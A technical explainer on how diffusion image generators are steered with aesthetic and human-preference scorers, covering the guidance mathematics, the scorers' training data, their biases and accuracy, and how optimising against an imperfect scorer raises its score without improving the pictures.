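# Exploiting aesthetic and human-preference scorers by guiding diffusion models

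## How a diffusion model makes an image, and where a score can enter

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Most of the strong ones are diffusion models or flow-matching models, two closely related designs that start from random noise and turn it into an image in steps. They learn from large collections of captioned pictures and reproduce roughly the full range of quality in them, though users mostly want pictures from the good end of that range.

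Researchers use a second network, a scorer, which takes an image, often together with its prompt, and returns one number meant to predict how much people will like the image. Papers usually call it a reward model. (The number is unrelated to the "score function" of diffusion theory, which is the gradient of a log-probability.) Since the scorer is a neural network, software can also compute its gradient, which is the direction in which to change the image so that the number rises fastest. Small steps in that direction raise the number but do not always improve the picture. Exploiting a scorer means raising the number without improving the picture.

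### From noise to picture

Training starts by spoiling pictures. The training program takes a clean image $x_0$ and mixes in Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$, an array of independent bell-curve random numbers of the same size as the image:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \varepsilon$$

As the noise level $t$ rises, the mixture goes from almost all picture to practically all noise. The training program generates the noise $\varepsilon$ itself, so it can train a network to predict $\varepsilon$ from the noisy image, the noise level and the prompt. A flow-matching network instead learns a velocity, which is the direction and speed of travel along a path between noise and picture. *How Generative Models Generate* (Chen, 2026) describes both methods side by side. The difference between them rarely matters for steering.

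Generation runs the other way. The sampler, the program that runs the generator, draws a fresh random array, the initial noise. The network predicts the noise in it, and removing that prediction gives a guess at the clean image:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\,\hat{\varepsilon}}{\alpha_t}$$

This is the denoised estimate. As Chen points out, it only partly determines the next step. The sampler moves part of the way towards the estimate, producing a slightly less noisy array, and then makes a new prediction from that array. The original diffusion recipe typically needed about 1,000 such steps, but later samplers need far fewer.

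A diffusion model removes noise in steps instead of jumping straight to its estimate of the clean image. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that even a perfectly trained network can only return the average of all the clean images that might lie behind the noisy one. Early on, many images fit, so their average is a blur. As the noise falls, fewer images fit and the estimate sharpens. The early steps therefore settle the picture's layout, and the late steps settle its detail.

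The blur makes a half-finished image hard to score. Most scorers work on clean pictures, so they are usually given the denoised estimate, which is an average of the pictures the noisy array could still become. The score of that average is not the same as the average score of the finished pictures. If the array could become a dog facing left or a dog facing right, either picture might score well, but the scorer receives a two-headed smear. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) describes this bias as potentially substantial at high noise, when the layout is still open. One alternative is to run the generator to the end several times from the same half-noisy array and average the resulting scores. This avoids the smear but often requires too much compute to be practical.

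Most current generators denoise a latent, a compressed array, which a separate network called the decoder then expands into a picture. Most scorers take pixels, so a gradient from the scorer must travel back through the decoder to reach the latent. If the method scores a denoised estimate, the gradient must then travel back through the generator as well. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute some of the difficulty and computational demands of optimising against scorers to this mismatch between pixels and latents, and they built a scorer that works on latents.

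### Where the randomness enters

Some samplers are deterministic, so the same initial noise and prompt always give the same picture. Others are stochastic and add a little fresh noise at every step, so the picture also depends on that noise. The popular sampler DDIM can do either, and setting its parameter $\eta$ to 0 switches the fresh noise off.

*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) treats generation, however many steps it takes, as a fixed function from $z$ to an image, where $z$ is a list of all the random numbers the sampler will use. This is a useful way to think about any kind of steering. With a deterministic sampler, $z$ is just the initial noise, while with a stochastic one it also includes an extra array for every step, which gives an optimiser many more numbers to adjust for the same image.

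If generation is a function, software can in principle compute how the final score responds to each number in $z$, but the length of the calculation makes this difficult. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in neural networks, works backwards from the result and multiplies together the effects of every step. Over fifty steps, a gradient that shrinks by a tenth at each step falls to about half a percent of its original size, while one that grows by a tenth at each step becomes more than a hundred times larger. The software also has to store the intermediate results of every step or compute them again.

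One-step generators avoid most of this. They are made by distillation, in which a student network is trained to do in a single pass what a slower teacher does in many. SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo, distilled from two versions of Stable Diffusion, are well-known examples. With only one pass, the gradient doesn't have to travel back through a long chain of steps, where it could fade or explode. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier methods, which optimised the noise of many-step generators, took between 10 and 40 minutes per image, while its own method, which uses one-step generators, took 20 to 50 seconds, including optimisation.

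### What ideal steering would produce

The goal cannot simply be the highest-scoring image. Somewhere among all possible arrays of pixels there is one with the top score, and there is no reason to expect it to look like anything. What the literature aims for instead is to keep the generator's own distribution and tilt it towards high scores:

$$p^{\star}(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p(x)\, \exp\big(w\, r(x)\big)$$

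Here $p(x)$ is the probability of image $x$ under the unmodified generator, $r(x)$ is its score, $w$ sets how much the score counts, and $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call $p(x)$ "naturalness" and treat the many steering methods as approximations to this one target. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) writes $\lambda$ for $w$, while Uehara and colleagues divide the score by $\alpha$, so their $\alpha$ is $1/w$.

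A larger $w$ gives the score more influence over which images are likely. If the generator makes two images equally often and one scores a point higher, the higher-scoring one is 2.7 times as likely under the tilted distribution at $w = 1$, and 148 times as likely at $w = 5$. An image that the generator makes a million times less often than an ordinary one must score 13.8 points higher to become equally likely at $w = 1$, but only 1.4 points higher at $w = 10$. A large $w$ can therefore make very rare images as likely as ordinary ones if the scorer overrates them by enough.

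The same target is also the distribution $q$ that maximizes the average score minus a penalty for differing from the generator's distribution.

$$\max_q\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[r(x)] - \tfrac{1}{w}\, \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over images drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each image is under the new distribution than under the old. It is zero if nothing has changed and infinite if the new distribution produces images that the old one never could.

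One line of algebra shows that the two problems have the same solution. Substituting the formula for $p^{\star}$ turns the penalised objective into $\frac{1}{w}\left(\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^{\star})\right)$. Since $Z$ does not depend on $q$ and a KL divergence is never negative, the objective is largest when $q = p^{\star}$. Lai and colleagues, who write $\beta$ for $1/w$, explain that with a small $\beta$ the result concentrates on high scores, loses diversity and becomes prone to reward hacking, while with a large $\beta$ it stays close to the original generator and its score improves little.

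The penalty is weaker protection than it sounds, particularly for variety. Suppose the new distribution keeps only one in a hundred of the generator's original pictures, in their old proportions. Its KL divergence from the original distribution is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6. At $w = 10$, a rise of 0.46 points in the average score is enough to offset that penalty. The formula therefore allows near-identical pictures as long as each one is plausible and scores well.

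The formula also doesn't correct for errors in the scorer. A steering method can fail because it samples inaccurately from the tilted distribution, as all practical methods do to some extent. Even a method that samples accurately can fail if the scorer gives high scores to the wrong images. A better sampler helps only with the first problem.

### Four places for a score to act

The simplest way to use a scorer is best-of-$N$ sampling, which generates $N$ images from different initial noises, scores them, and keeps the best. It needs no gradients and doesn't change the generator, so every candidate is an image the generator would have made anyway. But if only one image in a thousand is good enough, finding it takes about a thousand tries. Some methods save computation by discarding weak candidates when they are only partly denoised.

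A score can also guide the image during generation. In gradient guidance, the sampler computes the scorer's gradient at each step, usually through the denoised estimate, multiplies it by a guidance weight, and adds it to the generator's own update. Each gradient passes through the generator only once, so the method works on many-step generators without the long chain described above. However, the added gradients can produce images that the generator would never have made on its own.

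Noise optimisation changes the noise that goes into the denoising steps but not the steps themselves. It generates an image, scores it, adjusts the noise to raise the score, and repeats, typically for tens of rounds. The generator's weights stay frozen, but it is reliable only on noise that resembles its training noise, and the optimised noise may no longer do so.

Reward fine-tuning changes the weights of the generator. The developer trains it once, and each image then takes no more computation to generate than before. Tang and colleagues list two drawbacks. Every new scorer needs a new round of training, and the training uses a limited set of prompts, so its results may not carry over to others. Eyring and colleagues note that in some cases the set held fewer than 50 prompts. A bad fine-tuning run also affects every image the generator makes afterwards, while a badly chosen guidance weight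 spoils only one.

People sometimes combine these approaches without meaning to. HyperSDXL, one of the one-step generators that Eyring and colleagues optimised, had already undergone reward fine-tuning as part of its distillation, so even its unsteered images are skewed towards what some scorer rates highly.

### Reward hacking

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as what happens when optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true objective makes the result worse by that objective. For images, the stand-in is the scorer and the true objective is what people would think of the picture, so reward hacking means raising the score in ways that do not improve the picture in people's judgement.

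Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on a scorer that tended to give higher scores to pictures with people in them. Late in training, human figures began to appear in scenes whose prompts had not asked for any. The team also tracked a second scorer that they had kept out of the optimisation. Both scores rose at first, but later the held-out score stalled or fell, while the optimised score levelled off or fluctuated. Penalties for straying from the original generator delayed the problem.

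A held-out scorer is a convenient way to detect exploitation, but it is not conclusive, because it is also a network imitating people and may share the first scorer's bias. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) uses human judgement as the test, counting it as exploitation when scores go up while people rate the images worse. This is a better criterion but much more expensive to apply.

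Researchers use the term in slightly different ways. Eyring and colleagues apply it whenever a scorer gives a high number to an undesirable image. Tang and colleagues concentrate on the off-distribution case, in which the optimised image scores well but is no longer anything the original generator would produce. The unrequested human figures fall outside that case, because generators often make pictures of people and a hillside with a stranger on it is an ordinary output. A test of whether the image looks like the generator's normal work would not detect the problem.

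## What aesthetic and preference scorers measure

Work on steering diffusion models often uses four scorers: the LAION aesthetic predictor, ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2. Each is limited by the quality of the human judgements it was trained on, and those judgements came from different people answering different questions about different images. The LAION predictor takes only the image as input, while the other three also take the prompt. All four build on a network pretrained to match images with captions, which is BLIP for ImageReward and CLIP for the others.

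### CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has two parts. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a text encoder does the same for a caption. OpenAI trained the two together on images and captions from the internet, with the task of predicting which caption belongs to which image. After this training, a picture and a fitting caption have embeddings that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between them measures how well the text fits the picture:

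$$\mathrm{sim}(x, c) = \frac{E_{\text{img}}(x)\cdot E_{\text{txt}}(c)}{\lVert E_{\text{img}}(x)\rVert\,\lVert E_{\text{txt}}(c)\rVert}$$

Here $x$ is the image and $c$ is the caption or prompt. Researchers report this number, sometimes rescaled, as the CLIP score or CLIPScore, and use it to check whether an image matches its prompt. It predicts people's preferences poorly. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, tested it on pairs of images that annotators had compared. On one test set, annotators had chosen the image with the higher CLIP score only 57.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

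### The LAION aesthetic predictor

LAION is a non-profit that publishes very large image datasets, and its founder wanted a way to pick out the good-looking pictures. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes the result, a small model that takes the CLIP embedding of an image and predicts how people would rate it from 1 to 10. The model is linear:

$$r(x) = a\cdot E_{\text{img}}(x) + b$$

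Schuhmann also trained nonlinear versions, some with slightly lower error, but kept the linear one because its top-ranked pictures looked best to him. The loss in accuracy is probably small. *On the rankability of visual embeddings* (2025) tested both kinds of model on CLIP features and found that their rankings of photographs had correlations with people's ratings of 0.71 for the linear model and 0.73 for the nonlinear one.

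The vector $a$ is fixed after training, so the same direction in CLIP's feature space counts as "better" for every picture. The formula does not include the prompt, so if a user asks for a rusty bucket and the generator produces something closer to a sunset, the score may well go up.

The ratings come from three sources. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traces about 60% of the training images to AVA, a dataset of photographs from an online photography competition, with about 210 votes per picture. Another 34% are AI-generated images rated by 294 enthusiasts, mostly with one rating per image, and 50 of them supplied 87% of the ratings. The rest are logos rated by 18 volunteers. The competition's voters judged how good a photograph was for a set theme, while the other raters judged each image on its own. Photographs entered under themes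 such as fear also got lower marks on average, so a model trained on the raw averages may learn to give images lower scores because of their mood.

Taylor and colleagues then ran the predictor on 81,444 works of art. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored 6 or higher. The predictor gave 6.5 or more to 208 of 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès, a painter of city scenes, but to only one of 762 by Picasso. The predictor's scores also affect image generators, since the first version of Stable Diffusion was trained on images that scored 5 or higher.

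### Turning choices into scores

The other three scorers learn from choices instead of ratings. An annotator looks at two images made from the same prompt and picks one. The scorer gives the images scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, and a standard formula turns the gap into a predicted probability that a person picks the first:

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Training adjusts the network to lower the loss, which is $-\log P$ for the image the annotator chose, averaged over all comparisons. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's DALL·E 2, had already fitted the same kind of formula to 15,000 comparisons, using a linear model on CLIP embeddings.

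In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026), for example, ImageReward gave 0.79 to an attractive face from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a generator from 2022, and 0.51 to an unattractive face from the much newer GPT-Image-2. The gap is 0.28, and $1/(1+e^{-0.28})$ is 0.57, so the formula predicts that 57% of people would pick the attractive face. The loss would be 0.56 if an annotator picked that face and 0.84 if the annotator picked the other, in which case training would narrow or reverse the gap.

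The loss depends only on differences between the scores of images for the same prompt. Adding ten points to every image's score for one prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so a score on its own means little. Scales also differ between scorers. HPS v2.1, a later release of HPS v2, scored the same two faces 0.30 and 0.26, and a gap of 0.28 would be very large on that scale.

A lead of 3 points corresponds to a 95% chance of being picked, and a lead of 6 points to 99.8%, so the second 3 points add little to the chance that people would choose the image. But the tilted distribution that steering methods aim for uses the raw score, so an optimiser gains as much from the second 3 points as from the first.

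### Who judged, and what they had to judge

In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) built their scorer on BLIP, another network trained on images and captions. The scorer combines image and prompt features through cross-attention, which relates each part of the text to parts of the picture, and a small final network turns the result into a score. Annotators hired through a data-labelling company rated each image for its match with the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, then ranked four to nine images per prompt. This produced 136,892 compared pairs from 8,878 prompts. The network overfitted quickly on that amount of data, so the team froze 70% of its main layers.

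PickScore has the most natural judges, because they compared images made from their own prompts and knew what they wanted, including anything they hadn't written down. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) put a free image generator on the web. Users typed a prompt, got two images, and were asked to click the one they personally preferred or declare a tie. A new image then replaced the loser. The team used 583,747 choices by 4,375 users to fine-tune a large version of CLIP, so the score is still a similarity between the embeddings of image and prompt. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often ranks the prettier image first where plain CLIP does not, sometimes at the expense of matching the prompt.

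HPS v2 is a CLIP of the same size that Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on HPD v2, a dataset of 798,090 choices by paid annotators between images from nine generators and some real photographs. ChatGPT had first removed style words, such as artists' names, from the prompts. Under the written guidelines, annotators had to consider both looks and prompt match, but when the two conflicted, they had to rank the image with more appeal and fidelity first, even if the other matched the prompt better. Prompt match mainly decided the ranking when the images looked about equally good. In one of the guidelines' examples, the prompt is for a cat with two horns, and a clean picture of a cat with elf ears ranks above a blurry, malformed one.

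HPS v2 takes the prompt as input, but its annotators were deliberately instructed to prioritize how an image looks over how well it matches the prompt. If guiding a model with HPS v2 produces an attractive image that neglects part of the prompt, the high score may be consistent with those instructions.

### How often the scores match people's choices

Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, compared the scorers on four sets of human choices. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each scorer gave the higher score to the image people chose. MPS is a 2024 scorer built on CLIP, and HPSv3 is Ma and colleagues' own scorer. The last row shows how often another person made the same choice, as reported by the makers of the first three datasets.

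| | HPD v2 | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.1 | 60.8 | 57.1 | 48.6 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 76.8 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 59.9 |
| ImageReward | 74.0 | 61.1 | 65.1 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 79.8 | 70.5 | 61.6 | 65.6 |
| HPS v2 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 | 65.3 |
| MPS | 83.5 | 63.1 | 67.5 | 64.3 |
| HPSv3 | 85.4 | 72.8 | 66.8 | 76.9 |
| Another person | 78.1 | 68.0 | 65.3 | – |

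Chance is 50%, except on Pick-a-Pic, where ties count and random answers get 56.8%.

On ImageReward's test set two annotators disagree about a third of the time, and the best scorers do about as well as a second annotator. On HPD v2 several do better. This is less remarkable than it sounds. A network trained on many people's choices learns their average taste, and the average predicts a stranger's choice better than one other person's taste does. Wu and colleagues found that a single annotator matched the group's average ranking in 85.0% of pairs. A scorer that always returned that average would therefore match a single annotator 85.0% of the time, which leaves HPS v2, at 83.3%, little room to improve on this test. (Ma and colleagues give HPD v2 an average "convergence" of only 59.9%, which is probably a different measure from the 78.1% agreement between pairs of annotators.)

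Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's result superhuman because it beats their human experts' score of 68.0%. The experts were the team's friends and colleagues, who had to guess from the prompt alone what a stranger had wanted.

The aesthetic predictor, which has no access to the prompt, does no better than chance on Pick-a-Pic but gets 76.8% on HPD v2, more than ImageReward and nearly as much as a second annotator. One reason is that the HPD v2 annotation guidelines put looks first. Another is that HPD v2 pairs strong generators with weak ones. Annotators agreed on 93.1% of the comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a much weaker system, but on only 62.1% of those between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CogView2. A scorer can therefore be highly accurate on HPD v2 while making very little use of the prompt.

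### From test images to optimised images

Accuracy is an average over the images in a test set, nearly all of which are images that generators make in ordinary use. Suppose a scorer wildly overrates one such image in a million. ImageReward's test set of 6,399 comparisons would have at most about a 1% chance of containing one, and a single mistake would hardly change the accuracy. Best-of-10 sampling would come across such an image about once in 100,000 runs, but a gradient method could reach one in a few dozen steps. Off-distribution images are a bigger worry, because no annotator has compared them and nothing in the training keeps their scores low.

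Wu and colleagues' own tables provide some direct evidence, because two of their nine generators work by optimisation. VQGAN+CLIP adjusts the internal codes of an image decoder for 500 rounds to improve the CLIP match with the prompt. FuseDream similarly adjusts the inputs of a GAN, an older kind of generator. HPS v2's training data included no images from either. In all 36 pairings of image sources that leave out VQGAN+CLIP, HPS v2 agreed with the annotators more often than they agreed with each other. In six of the nine pairings that include it, HPS v2 agreed with them less often than they agreed with each other. Between VQGAN+CLIP and VQ-Diffusion, HPS v2 scored 51.5%, close to chance, while annotators agreed on 65.3%.

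FuseDream's images did not cause this problem, so optimisation alone cannot explain it. Perhaps the GAN kept the search close to ordinary pictures, while VQGAN's codes gave it more freedom. With 400 images per generator, this evidence is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the concern.

Accuracy can also fall without any optimisation. HPDv3 contains images from newer generators and high-quality photographs, and the four older scorers are only 59% to 66% accurate on it. Part of the drop must come from harder comparisons, since HPSv3 is also 8.5 points less accurate on it than on HPD v2.

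### Scorers built on vision-language models

Most scorers of 2025 and 2026 replace CLIP with a vision-language model, a large language model that also accepts images. HPSv3 uses the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL. Ma and colleagues trained it on over a million comparisons, including some they collected themselves by having 9 to 19 people judge each pair. HPSv3 outputs a mean score and a spread for each image, so that an annotator's mistake on a close pair has less influence on training.

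The larger network accounts for most of the gain. When Ma and colleagues trained a CLIP model under the same conditions, it reached 63.5% on HPDv3, against 76.9% for the full system. The 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL reached 66.3%. Dropping the spread and using the ordinary pairwise loss lowered the full system's score by only 0.6 points.

Other new scorers change what the network produces. ArtiMuse rates the aesthetics of images with an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model. *AesRM* (2026), a scorer for video, generates its verdict as text instead of adding a separate scoring layer. VisionReward uses separate questions about qualities such as lighting, colour and detail, and combines the answers in a weighted sum, so a user can check where a high total came from. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) object in *Position* that VisionReward's weights favour bright and cheerful pictures.

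They have a broader complaint about how HPSv3's makers chose their data. Annotators had to agree with professional artists on 16 of 20 trial pairs before they could start. Of the pairs that Ma and colleagues' annotators judged, training used only those with over 95% confidence. This keeps the labels clean but discards the pairs on which people disagree, which are likely to include unconventional pictures.

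### Prompts that ask for an ugly picture

Guo and colleagues tested how scorers rate images when the user wants something unattractive. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to include a few traits that people usually dislike, such as bad lighting or missing detail. Generators then made one image from each original caption and one from each rewritten prompt. Each scorer received both images with the rewritten prompt, and should have scored the second image higher if it fit that prompt better. The researchers used a large vision-language model to judge whether it did, and its judgments agreed strongly with those of human checkers.

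Plain CLIP picked the right image 91% of the time, and plain BLIP 97%. PickScore got 85%, ImageReward 76%, MPS 71% and HPS v2.1 57%. HPSv3 got 38%, well below chance. When one prompt called for a badly lit, noisy picture, HPSv3 gave 0.17 to the image that matched the prompt and 11.56 to the clean one that did not.

The scorer with the best record on ordinary images thus has the worst one here. The likelier cause is preference training, not a failure to interpret the prompts, because CLIP and BLIP handled the prompts without any such training. Guo and colleagues do not call this a technical failure, and in a sense they are right, since most people probably do prefer the clean picture and HPSv3 predicts what most people prefer. The problem is that steering uses this prediction to judge whether a particular user got what they asked for.

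Emotions show the same pattern. Guo and colleagues generated pictures of happy people, then edited only the expression to make them angry, afraid or sad. When the prompt asked for the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching picture higher than the happy one in 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so in 96%, 79% and 95% of cases.

The requested ugly images may simply have been bad AI images, so Guo and colleagues also took 2,928 photographs from AVA in which blur, grain or strange exposure was a deliberate choice. They compared each with a clean AI image made from a prompt that left the style out. HPSv3 scored the clean image 5.9 points higher on average, even though the prompt given to HPSv3 asked for the style. For photographs imitating worn or faulty film, the gap was 13.2 points on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 15. Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23,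 about half the score of a typical polished AI picture.

Some of the bias is already there in the judges. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank faces, telling them that all of the faces were AI-generated when half were real photographs. Even among the real photographs, people tended to rank the faces they found attractive as better images. The effect was smaller when the instruction was to judge fidelity or quality than when it was to judge by aesthetic preference. (*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that scores also vary with the apparent race and gender of the people shown.)

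The team tested whether the scorers had learned this by editing face images one trait at a time, producing 16,000 versions. Making a face more attractive raised the score most consistently for HPS v2.1 (correlation 0.68) and PickScore (0.64). ImageReward's correlation was only 0.30, and it disappeared when each image came with a detailed caption. ImageReward's annotators had to rate prompt match and fidelity before ranking images, which may have drawn their attention away from the faces, but the scorer also differs from the others in its network and training images.

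## Steering each denoising step with a scorer's gradient

Gradient guidance aims to sample from the tilted distribution, which multiplies each image's probability under the generator by $\exp(w\,r(x))$. This formula applies to finished images, but a sampler works mostly on noisy ones, so guidance also requires working out what the tilt implies for them.

### The exact guided step

Suppose someone collected images from the tilted distribution and added noise to them as in training. The density of the resulting noisy arrays would be

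$$p^{\star}_t(x_t) = \int p^{\star}(x_0)\, q(x_t \mid x_0)\, dx_0 = \frac{1}{Z}\; p_t(x_t)\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{w\,r(x_0)} \,\big|\, x_t\big]$$

Here $q(x_t \mid x_0)$ is the density of the noisy array given the clean image, and $p_t$ is the density of noisy arrays under the unmodified generator. The second equality follows from substituting the formula for $p^{\star}$ and using Bayes' rule to replace $p(x_0)\,q(x_t \mid x_0)$ with $p_t(x_t)\,p(x_0 \mid x_t)$.

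A diffusion generator's noise prediction is an estimate of the gradient of $\log p_t$, multiplied by $-\sigma_t$. Taking the logarithm of the formula and then the gradient with respect to $x_t$ removes the constant $Z$ and leaves

$$\nabla \log p^{\star}_t(x_t) = \nabla \log p_t(x_t) + \nabla \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{w\,r(x_0)} \,\big|\, x_t\big]$$

The first term is what the generator already supplies, and the second is the guidance. In terms of the denoised estimate, the guided sampler uses

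$$\hat{x}_0^{\star} = \hat{x}_0 + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\alpha_t}\, \nabla \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{w\,r(x_0)} \,\big|\, x_t\big]$$

and otherwise runs as before. *VaLoP* (2026) gives the same update for flow models.

Estimating the extra term accurately would take many complete generations at every step, especially when $w$ is large, because the few best-scoring images then dominate the expectation.

### The shortcut

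Practical methods replace the whole expression with the score of the denoised estimate. *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026), which steers an agent's actions instead of images but uses the same algebra, splits the replacement into two approximations:

$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{w\,r(x_0)} \,\big|\, x_t\big] \;\approx\; w\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x_0) \,\big|\, x_t\big] \;\approx\; w\, r(\hat{x}_0)$$

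The first approximation replaces an exponential average with a plain one, which is accurate only if the possible final scores, multiplied by $w$, are close together. The second replaces the average score with the score of the average picture, which can be an image like the two-headed dog.

*Inference-Time Search Using Side Information for Diffusion-Based Image Reconstruction* (Farahbakhsh, Kunde et al., 2025) derives a bound on the combined error for scorers that return values between 0 and 1 and do not change too abruptly. At low noise, the bound's leading term is proportional to $w$ times the spread of the clean images that are still possible, so the shortcut is safest late in the process and at low weights.

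Their proof also contains an identity that helps explain what guidance can change. The gradient of $r(\hat{x}_0)$ has to travel back through the generator to reach $x_t$, and for a perfectly trained generator this multiplies it by a covariance matrix:

$$\frac{\partial \hat{x}_0}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_0 \mid x_t)$$

Inserting this into the guided update cancels the noise-level factors. The shortcut moves the denoised estimate by

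$$w\;\mathrm{Cov}(x_0 \mid x_t)\;\nabla r(\hat{x}_0)$$

The covariance describes how the clean pictures that are still possible differ. If they all have the dog on the left, the covariance is zero in the directions that would move the dog, and the scorer's gradient cannot move it at any ordinary weight. If they differ only in the texture of the dog's fur, guidance can change only that texture. In the early steps guidance can still change almost everything, but the scorer's input is only a blur. Trained networks follow the identity only approximately.

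### A one-dimensional example

Even perfect guidance can do harm. Suppose each output of a generator is a single number $x$, drawn from the standard normal distribution $N(0,1)$. The scorer returns $r(x) = x$, but the output's true value is $x - x^2/4$, which peaks at $x = 2$ and then falls.

The tilted density is proportional to $e^{-x^2/2}\,e^{wx}$. Completing the square turns this into $e^{-(x-w)^2/2}$ times a constant, so the tilted distribution is $N(w,1)$. The weight moves the mean to $w$ and leaves the spread alone. The mean score is then $w$, and since the average of $x^2$ is $w^2+1$, the mean true value is

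$$w - \frac{w^2+1}{4}$$

| Weight $w$ | Mean score | Mean true value | Unguided outputs at or above the mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 2.3% |
| 4 | 4 | −0.25 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 6 | 6 | −3.25 | 1 in a billion |

Raising the guidance weight $w$ from 0 to 2 improves the outputs. By $w = 4$ they are no better than unguided outputs, and at higher weights they are worse, even though the score keeps rising at the same rate.

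The shortcut plays no part in this, because here it is exact. Given the noisy value, the clean one is Gaussian with mean $\hat{x}_0$ and some variance $v$, so

$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{w x_0} \,\big|\, x_t\big] = w\hat{x}_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}w^2 v$$

The variance depends on the noise level but not on $x_t$, so the last term has no gradient. This leaves the gradient of $w\,r(\hat{x}_0)$, which is exactly what the shortcut uses, so all of the damage comes from the scorer.

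Yet this scorer would do very well in an ordinary test on unguided outputs, where its scores have a correlation of 0.94 with the true values. At $w = 6$, the correlation is −0.98 because nearly all the outputs lie beyond the peak, where a higher score means a worse output.

*Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) gives a general result of this kind. The divergence between the distribution tilted by the true value and the one tilted by an approximate score depends on the variance of the scorer's error, measured under tilts between the two. An error that is the same for every image therefore adds no divergence, but a small error on ordinary images does not guarantee a small divergence. In the example, the error's variance is 0.125 over unguided outputs and 9.1 over outputs at $w = 6$.

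If the scorer were correct and the sampling exact, a high weight would be harmless. Tilting by the true value, $x - x^2/4$, gives a normal distribution with mean $2w/(2+w)$, which approaches the peak at 2 from below as $w$ grows. At $w = 6$ the mean is 1.5 and the mean true value is 0.875.

### Where the shortcut goes wrong

That correct scorer is curved, so the shortcut no longer matches the exact formula. At the start of generation the array holds almost no information, so the denoised estimate is 0 and the variance is 1. With $w = 6$, exact guidance moves the estimate to 1.5. The shortcut uses only the scorer's slope at 0, which is 1, and moves the estimate by $6 \times 1 \times 1$, to 6, even though the slope falls to zero at 2. Later steps recompute the slope and push the estimate back, so the final output need not be this far off, but those steps have to correct an error that guidance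 introduced.

Curvature can also make the shortcut miss a reward. Suppose the scorer returns 0 for anything below 2 and 1 for anything above it. At an estimate of 0, the scorer's slope is zero, so the shortcut does nothing. But some of the possible outputs lie above 2, and the exact formula at $w = 6$ would move the estimate to about 2.1.

Even with a linear scorer, the shortcut can be wrong if the generator's distribution is not Gaussian. Suppose the output $x$ is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the score is again $x$. At $w = 4$, exact guidance moves the estimate from 0 to 0.999, while the shortcut moves it to 4. The exact term is an average over outputs the generator could produce, so unlike the shortcut, it can't move the estimate outside their range.

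Something similar may explain the results of an experiment in *Are we really tilting?* (2026), which guided FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter generator, with a score for blueness. The score is the average of the blue channel minus those of the red and green channels. For one prompt, plain guidance produced a flat blue image without the artist and candles it was supposed to show, while a damped version produced a very blue image that kept the artist and the warm candlelight. For another prompt, plain guidance washed the orange out of a fox's fur.

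The blueness score measures blueness correctly by definition, so this failure differs slightly from the one in the one-dimensional example. A very blue picture with an artist in it was possible, but plain guidance did not produce it.

### From universal guidance to the methods of 2026

The earliest form of this technique, classifier guidance, steered generators towards a category such as "goldfinch". It needed a classifier trained on noisy images, whereas preference scorers are trained on clean ones. Diffusion posterior sampling, a 2022 method for restoring damaged images, avoided training on noisy images by evaluating its objective on the diffusion model's estimate of the clean image at each step.

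Universal guidance and FreeDoM, both from 2023, extended this to almost any network with a gradient. Both can also repeat a step by adding noise back to the array and guiding it again, so the generator can repair what the scorer's gradient has disturbed. Loss-guided diffusion, from the same year, scores several random samples around the denoised estimate instead of the estimate alone. MPGD takes the gradient with respect to the denoised estimate itself, which saves computation by not backpropagating through the generator but loses the covariance factor.

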